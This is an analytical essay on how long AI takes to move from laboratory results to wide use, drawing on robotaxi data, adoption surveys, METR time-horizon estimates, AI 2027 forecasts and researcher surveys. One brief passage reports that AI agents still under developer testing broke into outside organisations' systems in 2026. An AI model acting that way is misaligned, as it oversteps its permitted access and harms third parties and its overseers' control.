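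In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared his 50-city prediction correct in the summer of 2026, 18 months early, even after agreeing to count services with remote staff. He expected Waymo to have ten cities by the end of 2026 and could not see it growing fivefold in 2027. Waymo exceeded his estimate. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that it had 15 cities by October and 15 more marked "up next". If it opened all of them by the end of 2027, it would have 30, so Brooks will probably still be right.

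### The scale of the services in late 2026

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The report of that plan relies on unnamed sources, and the industry's record is a reason to doubt it, although Brooks notes that Waymo usually opens the cities it has promised.

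The best data come from California, where Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. However, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) shows that the weekly rate was only about 8% above its previous peak in April. Growth in Waymo's oldest markets may therefore be slowing, while new cities keep the national total rising.

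Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October 2026. Its cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and had driven more than 390 million in total, according to Baidu (2026). But Apollo Go was still only testing in London and Hong Kong, and some of the kilometres were driven with a safety driver on board. Of the 350 million kilometres driven by the summer, about 240 million were fully driverless, according to the Chinese news site FintecDaily. In the third quarter, Waymo's California fleet drove 33.3 million miles (about 54 million kilometres), more than Apollo Go drove worldwide.

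Waymo's cars are not yet in wide use. People in California drive more than 300 billion miles a year. At its third-quarter rate, Waymo would drive about 133 million miles a year, or 0.04% of that total, and its cars would carry no passenger for nearly half of those miles.

### Why it took so long

A car can handle ordinary traffic well and still be unready, because the dangerous situations are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. US drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

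P(no deaths) = e^(−r × n)

A fleet with the human death rate, r per mile, would have a 5% chance of driving n = 3 / r miles, or about 275 million, without a death. Driving that far without a death would therefore give 95% confidence that a fleet's true rate is below the human one. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's California fleet now covers it in about two years, but it could only grow that large by carrying the public before Waymo had this proof of safety.

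Evidence on less severe crashes arrives sooner because they are more common. Waymo claims that in its first 127 million driverless miles it had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* notes that critics dispute such comparisons. California's figures show 201 Waymo collisions in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although Waymo's cars drove 18% further. The figures include any contact, however slight.

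Some rare events affect the whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars then blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

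A rough calculation shows why the staff could not cope. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about 73 times an hour. At two minutes per case, two or three people could handle the average load. But if 1,000 cars needed help every ten minutes during a power cut, Waymo would need 200 people. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars.

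Waymo's chief safety officer told US senators that the company's remote agents answer the car's questions but do not steer it (*Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help*, The Straits Times, 2026). About half of these agents work in the Philippines. Other staff talk to passengers, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door left open. Brooks wrote in January that cars were believed to need remote advice every few miles. California's later figures imply about one assisted stop every 200 miles, although they may leave out advice given to moving cars. Waymo has one agent for every 43 cars, so it has removed most of the labour of driving, but it can't yet run the service without people.

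Approval has come one place at a time, and regulators can withdraw it. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion of Waymo's reported area from five counties to 18. In October the company added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But in November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from freeways after three drove into a construction zone and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, according to the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА (2026, *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*). It had already suspended them for more than two months that summer.

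In China, a malfunction at one company delayed the whole robotaxi industry. More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, stranding passengers. The government then stopped issuing new permits, so no robotaxi company could add cars or enter another city, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Officials had already frozen permits for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take drivers' jobs. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that permits resumed in July 2026. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outer districts, and by early September Baidu had not publicly explained the malfunction.

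Cost has been the other cause of long delay. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Those figures include other businesses, but Waymo itself raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Empty driving adds to the expense. The share of Waymo's California miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9% in one quarter, so its cars drove 1.92 miles for each mile with a passenger, up from 1.70. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons for the increase, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and cars preparing for new areas.

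Rare events probably explain more of the delay than any other obstacle. They are the main reason the cars need remote staff and regulators approve the cars in stages, and both add to the cost. A chatbot that drafts emails has no comparable problem, because its user can delete a bad draft. An AI agent that pays bills or prescribes medicine would be closer to a driverless car.

### What adoption figures count

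Chatbots have spread much faster. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, a little over three years after launch. The count includes anyone who sends at least one message in a week, so someone who asks a single question counts the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day.

Surveys of firms give lower numbers. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. A firm counts as a user if one employee uses AI for one purpose, and a small shop counts as much as a company with 50,000 workers. The figure can therefore overstate how much AI each firm uses and understate the share of workers whose employers use it. An earlier question asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes to it in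 the autumn of 2025. Most of the jump between the two series therefore comes from the change in the question.

The increase from 18% to 22% can give a rough idea of how long wide use will take. New technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of use (the share of firms using the technology divided by the share not using it) grow by a constant factor each year. The odds rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months, or by about 46% a year. At that rate, half of US firms would use AI by late 2029 and 80% by about the middle of 2033. If use instead grew in a straight line, by six points a year, it would reach half in the spring of 2031. Eight months is a short period for fitting any curve, and these estimates don't cover when firms will use AI for most of their work.

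Large companies are further ahead. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling means extending a system beyond a pilot, a trial with a limited group of users. A company can be scaling agents in customer service while its other departments have none. The share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, though wider use might have made those effects larger, which a yes-or-no question would not measure.

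*Labor market impacts of AI*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, compares what language models could do with what people use them for. It takes earlier ratings of which work tasks a language model could in theory do at least twice as fast, then looks for those tasks in people's use of Claude. In computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical share was 94% and the observed share was 33%. The comparison leaves out people who use other companies' models, which makes the gap look too wide. The theoretical ratings also date from 2023 and don't account for many practical obstacles, such as access to a firm's files. The 61-point gap is therefore partly due to slow adoption and partly due to tasks that the product can't yet do in a real office.

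These figures can all be accurate, because many people have tried AI, fewer firms use it, and fewer still have built it into their work. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found the same pattern in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the survey study behind the figures that Narayanan cites. About 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. A forecaster who cares about productivity should start with hours or tasks, because the number of users can grow very large before output changes much.

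### What electric motors did to factories

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models do not remove the limits on how quickly AI comes into wide use. Where mistakes are dangerous, users have to establish that a system is safe. Elsewhere, people have to learn what it is good for, and organisations have to change jobs, contracts and habits. The pace of these changes depends on people and institutions, so a hospital would not necessarily change its procedures any sooner if a laboratory doubled its rate of progress.

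Their main historical example comes from the economist Paul David, who published *The Dynamo and the Computer* in 1990. At the time economists were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. David showed that electricity had also been slow to raise it. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, some 40 years after Edison's station opened.

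Factory owners had sensible reasons for the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners had already paid for this equipment, and much of it still worked. Many who bought electric motors used one to turn the old shafts, which saved some fuel but left the building, the machines and the work almost unchanged.

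The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Without the shafts, owners could build lighter single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also stop one machine for repair without stopping the others. But this required new factories, cheaper electricity, and engineers and architects who knew how to design for it. David found that growth in the use of these motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

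A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the owner who put an electric motor on the old shaft. The companies whose programmers wrote code faster than their colleagues could review it had likewise sped up one step and kept the rest. Early gains can therefore be small even when the technology is good. This doesn't mean AI will also take 40 years. Part of that period was spent waiting for old engines to wear out and for power to become cheap, whereas most firms already own the computers on which AI runs.

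### Will AI spread faster?

The most obvious reason to expect a shorter delay is that software can be distributed quickly. OpenAI can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, while an electricity company had to run a wire to every factory. This argument is strong for the first use of a product but weaker for the changes that follow. Waymo can copy better driving software to all its cars overnight, but it still needs a depot and a permit in the next city. Delivery also does not guarantee use, as shown by the users who had OpenAI's "thinking" models for almost a year without choosing them.

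A more important argument is that capable AI could help with its own deployment. An AI agent might connect itself to a firm's old software, write training material and prepare documents for a regulator, whereas a steam engine could not redesign a factory for electric motors. The AI Futures Project expects advanced systems to spread quickly for reasons like these, and Sarma and colleagues also allow for the possibility.

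How much time AI saves in introducing a new system depends on which tasks cause the delay. Suppose a hospital needs six years: two for technical work and training, and four for clinical trials, contracts and approval. If AI did the technical work and training ten times faster, the total would fall only to 4.2 years. Getting below four years would require shorter trials or faster decisions. AI might help with those, for example by finding suitable patients, but a trial that follows patients for two years would still take at least two years. In a small firm with one owner and no regulator, AI might remove nearly all of the delay.

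Slow average adoption can also hide fast change in particular fields. If a tenth of firms were in an industry where 90% used AI, and only 14% of all other firms did, the average would be about 22%, the same as the Census figure. A forecaster looking only at the average would miss that industry. Software development is the closest real example, since many programmers now have agents write whole changes. Rapid change there might also make the next AI model arrive sooner, whereas rapid change in a field like hairdressing would have little effect on it.

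Driverless cars provide evidence for both sides of this debate. The long wait before 2020 supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because better laboratory results did not remove the need for safety evidence, local approval and money. The tenfold growth in Waymo's weekly rides since May 2024 supports their critics by showing that use can grow quickly once a product is good enough. If capable AI agents follow the same pattern, surveys taken during the slow period would be a poor guide to how quickly use grows afterward.

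### Can AI matter before it becomes a product?

All the figures above count customers. A developer can use a model internally months before release, and can keep using one it withholds from the public for safety. If such a model speeds up AI research, it could affect the world through later systems, even if almost nobody outside the company ever uses it.

The laboratories report rapid growth in this kind of use. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude produced more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate may be biased in Claude's favour. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined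 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

These measure how much work AI does, and research can speed up by much less. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which is closer to a measure of how much research has sped up. The acceleration may not continue, because each advance in AI may be harder to achieve than the one before.

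Greenblatt's rule of thumb gives a simple way to see what continued acceleration requires. Suppose each new generation of models multiplies researchers' output by m, which by that rule makes progress m^0.55 times as fast if computing stays the same, and the next generation needs d times as much progress to build. The time from one generation to the next then changes by this factor:

time for next generation / time for this one = d / m^0.55

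If each generation doubles researchers' output, m^0.55 is about 1.46. With d at 1.3, each generation takes 11% less time than the last, and the feedback sustains itself. With d at 1.6, each takes about 10% longer, so progress slows down even though AI helps. More computing would shorten the time in both cases. A small difference in d can therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, and evidence that AI has already sped up research doesn't show which is happening.

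Internal use can also affect people outside the company more directly. In 2026, AI agents that their developers were still testing broke into the systems of several outside organisations. Forecasts of security risks may therefore need to start before public release, even if the forecaster is right that the economy will adopt AI slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that laboratories can get very far by themselves. They argue that developers need wide deployment to find out where their systems fail, and that in many fields the knowledge they need exists only inside organisations and is often unwritten. Customers also pay for much of the computing that goes into the next model. If they are right, slow adoption would eventually slow the laboratories as well.

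How far this holds depends on whether a developer can check the results in the laboratory. A program can test whether code runs or a mathematical proof is valid, so models can improve at these tasks with few customers. AI research can be only partly checked this way, because a computer can measure whether a training run improved a score but not whether the researchers chose a useful score. Getting better at treating patients or driving through a city depends much more on real-world experience. Waymo designed its confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and they worked during smaller power cuts. It did not learn that the requests could lead to blocked junctions across a city until it had enough cars on the streets for that to happen.

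## How many years does the gap add to a forecast?

A forecaster who has a date for a laboratory result can estimate the date of wide use by adding the time a product takes to match that result and the time people and organisations take to adopt it. The formula below is simple arithmetic for the purpose of explanation, not a finding from the literature:

total delay = d × log₂(k) + L

Here d is the number of months laboratory ability takes to double, k is how many times weaker the deployed version is, and L is the institutional delay in months. The logarithm is the number of doublings by which the product lags. A product eight times weaker is three doublings behind, so if ability doubles every four months, the product arrives a year later.

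The formula needs a measure of ability that can double, and the time horizon is the most convenient one. When separate causes shorten a product's horizon, their factors multiply, so their delays add up. If a customer's need for reliability cuts the usable horizon to a quarter, and messier work halves it again, k is 8 and the delay is three doubling times. A better harness that doubles the product's horizon shortens the delay by one doubling time.

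### What a higher success rate costs in months

METR estimates time horizons at both 50% and 80% success. Dividing the 50% horizon by the 80% horizon gives a value of k for a customer who needs 80% success. This ratio covers only part of the deployment gap, because both horizons describe the same model on the same test. It leaves out price, safeguards and the difference between test tasks and real ones.

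METR (2026) estimated that, on its original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio of the two, k, is 10.7, or 3.4 doublings. The delay is therefore about 14 months if horizons double every four months, and about 24 months if they double every seven.

The next table repeats the calculation for two later models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | k | Delay at d = 4 | Delay at d = 7 |
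|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard estimate | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 13 months | 24 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 | at least 9 months | at least 17 months |

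The gap seems to have halved by the time of Mythos Preview, but that model's 50% horizon is a lower bound. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. If the true horizon were 33 hours, k would be 10.7 again.

The two rows for Opus 4.6 show how much depends on the analysis. METR fits a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is

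1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It follows that k = 4^(1/β), so k depends only on the steepness of the curve. For Opus 4.5, β is about 0.58.

A few failures on very short tasks can make the fitted curve much flatter. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so when models occasionally fail them, a flatter curve fits the data better. METR (2026) tested this in March by counting Opus 4.6 as successful on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With these altered data, k would be a little over 4, and the delay would be about eight months instead of 13 if horizons double every four months.

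Errors in the human times also make k too large. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its newer set, and estimated the rest. It thinks 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be overestimated, which raises the 50% horizon of the best models, while noise in general lowers the 80% horizon. METR's correction brings k for Opus 4.6 down to 6, though METR is very unsure how large the correction should be.

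The sampling error is also large. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 289-minute estimate runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes. With the 80% horizon held at 27 minutes, k could range from 4 to 47, and the delay at a four-month doubling time from 8 to 22 months. The two horizons come from the same curve, so their errors are related and these ranges are only a rough guide.

The delay also depends on which doubling time is used for d. On the original tasks, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 165 days from 2023 and every 109 days from 2024, which gives delays of 22, 19 and 12 months for Opus 4.5. The newer tasks give 89 days from 2024, but a forecaster shouldn't combine that with a k from the old ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both sets and found that one doubling on the old set corresponds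 to about 1.2 on the new, though seven models is a small sample.

At recent rates of progress, a reasonable estimate of the wait for 80% reliability is therefore about a year, though it could be much shorter or longer. Many customers need reliability well above 80%.

### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, so its chance of still being on course halves at regular intervals. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

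If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). Setting this equal to the required success rate p and solving for t gives:

horizon at success rate p = h × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, since log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. The 99% horizon is a sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, and closing that gap takes 6.1 doublings. For 99.9%, it takes 9.4 doublings. Each extra nine divides the horizon by ten and adds another 3.3 doublings.

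The table compares Ord's model with METR's curve when the curve passes through both horizons of Opus 4.5. The delays are based on horizons doubling every four months.

| Success rate needed | Constant chance of failure | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 doublings, 7 months | 3.4 doublings, 14 months |
| 90% | 2.7 doublings, 11 months | 5.4 doublings, 22 months |
| 99% | 6.1 doublings, 2 years | 11.3 doublings, almost 4 years |
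| 99.9% | 9.4 doublings, 3 years | 17.0 doublings, almost 6 years |

The last two figures for METR's curve are hard to believe. They imply that Opus 4.5 could reach 99% reliability only on tasks of seven seconds or less, which probably reflects the curve's limits more than the model's. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could distort the result.

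Ord's model fails much earlier, at 80%. It predicts that k, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, will be 3.1 for every model. Ord was working with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons of 59 and 15 minutes gave a ratio of about 4, which was close enough given the noise. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is 10.7. Under Ord's model, its 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of 84 minutes, which is below METR's confidence interval.

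One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's chance of failing per minute stays constant throughout each task, but its 50% horizon is 20 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Over all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about two hours and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is therefore more than 5, compared with 3.1 for either kind of task alone. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

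Another explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. In February 2026 Ord accepted this explanation in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the rate change, and found that it fell during the task for every model he tested, and faster still for humans. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's rate to fall more like a human's, which would have explained its odd pair of horizons, and was puzzled when it didn't.

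He may have changed his mind too soon. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows mathematically that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling failure rate. Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help distinguish the two. Using this idea on METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model, and signs of a rising one for the five leading models in the older data. With the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had measured or estimated the human times. The analysis relies on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data, such as that a two-hour task resembles the first two hours of a longer one. AI assistants also did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports having checked it.

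A forecaster needs to know which explanation is right because each implies a different delay before deployment. A firm can already use an agent that fails only on certain tasks, and METR found roughly this pattern for GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

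A study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao summarises, supports the same conclusion. Averaged over models, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, a 50% chance of four successes in a row would require an 84% success rate on each attempt, so this length would be even shorter than the 80% horizon. It was much longer than the 80% horizon, so failures must be concentrated in particular tasks.

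So the 14 months for Opus 4.5 is probably too long for a firm that can learn which jobs the agent handles well, and about right for one that has to accept whatever work comes in. Nobody has a good estimate for 99% reliability. Ord points out that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's, although the two fit the data about equally well. Under the delay formula, that factor of 20 makes a difference of 17 months if horizons double every four months.

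### What if the gap is growing?

So far k has been constant, which makes the delay the same for every target. If k grows, the product improves more slowly than the laboratory version and falls further behind. When laboratory ability doubles every d months and the gap doubles every w months, deployed ability doubles every

1 / (1/d − 1/w) months

With d at 4 months and w at 12 months, this is 1 / (1/4 − 1/12), or 6 months. If k is 10.7 today, the following table shows how long the product takes to match a laboratory result, depending on when the laboratory achieves it.

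| Date of the laboratory result | Delay if k stays at 10.7 | Delay if k doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 14 months | 21 months |
| In 1 year | 14 months | 27 months |
| In 3 years | 14 months | 39 months |
| In 5 years | 14 months | 51 months |

Each further year of the forecast adds six months to the error. After one year, the forecast is only a few months off, and a forecaster might blame bad luck rather than the wrong growth rate. In the extreme case, the gap doubles as fast as laboratory ability and the product never improves.

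Past data suggest a steady gap between the 50% and 80% reliability horizons. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and that both doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 and 207 days. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was higher, but the figures for Mythos Preview are too uncertain to show whether that began a trend.

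The gap between test tasks and real work may be growing. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted, and Naam argues that the difference is increasing every month. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers one company for four months. Staff may also give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hold the success rate down.

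*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at those that need judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. That is good evidence that k is larger for work without a clear right answer. Showing that k is growing would take several such measurements over time.

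Secrecy can widen the gap too. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up its own development) notes that the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only if you count models the company hasn't released. Someone who estimates d from public releases alone may therefore underestimate how fast laboratories are progressing.

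### Why faster progress may barely change the date

Faster laboratory progress reduces the first term of the formula but doesn't by itself reduce L. If k is 10.7, d is four months and L is five years, the total delay is 14 + 60 = 74 months, and L accounts for 81% of that. If laboratories progress twice as fast, d falls to two months, but the total falls only to 67 months.

Such a change in speed is possible, since METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress has already roughly doubled. It would also bring the laboratory result much closer. A result 12 doublings away would arrive in two years instead of four, and wide use would come in 7.6 years instead of 10.1. Most of the time saved would come from the earlier invention, and only seven months from a shorter delay between invention and wide use.

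Where adoption is quick, L makes up less of the delay. For a small software firm that needs six months to change its habits, the total delay is about 20 months, of which L is less than a third. Halving d would cut the total to 13 months. Forecasters who think mainly about programmers could therefore use the same formula as those who think mainly about hospitals, yet disagree with them about whether faster progress matters much.

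Five years is only an example, since institutional delays for past technologies have ranged from a few years to several decades. Adding L at the end is also a simplification. A hospital could start writing procedures and training staff with today's weaker product, so much of the five years could pass while the product improves. If all the preparation overlapped with that improvement, the total would be 60 months instead of 74. But a regulator might require a new trial for each new model, in which case frequent improvements could make L longer. Price adds another delay, which may also overlap with the others.

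### How the AI Futures Project gets from tests to real work

The AI Futures Project faced the same problem in the forecast behind its scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025. It tried to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that could do AI researchers' coding much faster and more cheaply than they can. It used two models, which account for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work in different ways.

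The simpler model extends the trend in METR's 80% horizon until it reaches a threshold, and forecasters allow for the gap by raising that threshold. Nikola Jurkovic set it at tasks that take a person six weeks, while Eli Lifland, who made a large allowance for the limits of METR's tasks, set it at ten years. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long, or 6.3 doublings, which adds 28 months to the forecast at the model's starting rate of 4.5 months per doubling.

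But the forecasters gave about 40% probability to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings between six weeks and ten years come late in the sequence and are very short, so the same disagreement changes the forecast by only about eight months. The doubling times add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite, so a system passes any threshold by then, however weak it started out on real work.

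The forecasters preferred their second model. It first estimates when AI will master RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering, and then how much longer AI will take to complete month-long projects with clear instructions and automatic checks. It then adds a separate wait for each remaining difference from real work, such as larger bodies of code, a lack of ready-made feedback, and cost and speed. These waits total 24.5 months at the forecasters' central estimates, compared with about 18 for the step from RE-Bench to month-long projects. Unlike L, these waits get shorter in the model as AI speeds up research.

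In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism. He objected most strongly to the curve with shrinking doubling times. On that curve, the horizon becomes infinite on the same date even if it starts at a few nanoseconds, and he found little argument or evidence for choosing it. He fitted METR's data with it and with another three-parameter curve. Both fitted well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

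He also found that the simulation didn't use the curve the forecasters had drawn through RE-Bench scores, but dates they had chosen themselves. He said their estimates of the waits after the benchmark were guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody could check them against data.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied for the project. They acknowledged several mistakes and unclear passages, promised corrections and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They did not accept that the criticism undermined their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland defended the model's complexity, arguing that a forecast should include a best guess for each factor that matters, and the two asked what better model people should use in the meantime. Lifland had already revised the model to treat the 10% as uncertain and had moved his central date for a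 superhuman coder about two years later.

Titotal's objection to the curve is convincing, because under that curve even an enormous gap between tests and real work barely changes the forecast date. His objection to the guessed waits is weaker, because a forecaster who leaves them out is also guessing, in effect that k is 1.

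## Have AI forecasts allowed for the gap?

Most well-known forecasts of advanced AI leave out the deployment lag because they are about what a machine could do. Reading them as dates for changes in working life adds an assumption that the forecasters did not make. Some past forecasts have been too early and others too late, but few have reached the date when they can be checked.

### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

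AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports what 2,778 researchers predicted in October 2023. Some estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, and others estimated when the full automation of labour (FAOL) would be feasible.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the question on full automation of labor (FAOL), an occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". Both questions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and include the instruction "Think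 feasibility, not adoption."

On average, the respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves, so these dates may differ from the middle respondent's answer, and a group of firm doubters can make them much later. If 40% of respondents thought a milestone had no chance this century, the average could reach 50% this century only if the others gave it an average chance of about 83%.

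The two questions are almost the same if read literally. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asked whether respondents really expected such machines to go largely unused for generations, even while the machines did AI research better than people.

The survey's wording contradicts Sarma and colleagues' statement that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. If they were right, the 69 years would be an estimate of the deployment lag. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, since it is hard to imagine an automated economy without imagining people using the machines, but the answers from different years make it unlikely that they were estimating a real delay.

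| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last column probably does not measure how long researchers expect society to take to adopt AI. If it did, their estimate of that delay would have risen by 29 years between 2016 and 2022, then fallen by 35 years by autumn 2023. ChatGPT, released between the 2022 and 2023 estimates, may have changed their minds about the technology, but hospitals and building firms did not become decades quicker at adopting it.

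The design of the questions is a more likely cause. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" without examples.

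Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Suppose a respondent sees a 20% chance of a disaster that permanently stops AI research. Her 50% date for FAOL would then be the year by which she would give it a 62.5% chance if there were no disaster (0.5 / 0.8). This could make her answer years later, but probably not 69 years later.

Other results in the survey show that wording can have effects this large. With HLMI defined the same way, the 50% date was 17 years away among respondents who named the year for a given probability, and 34 years away among those who gave the probability for a given year. The survey also asked people how much of the progress towards human-level performance their own field had made during their careers. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for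 FAOL.

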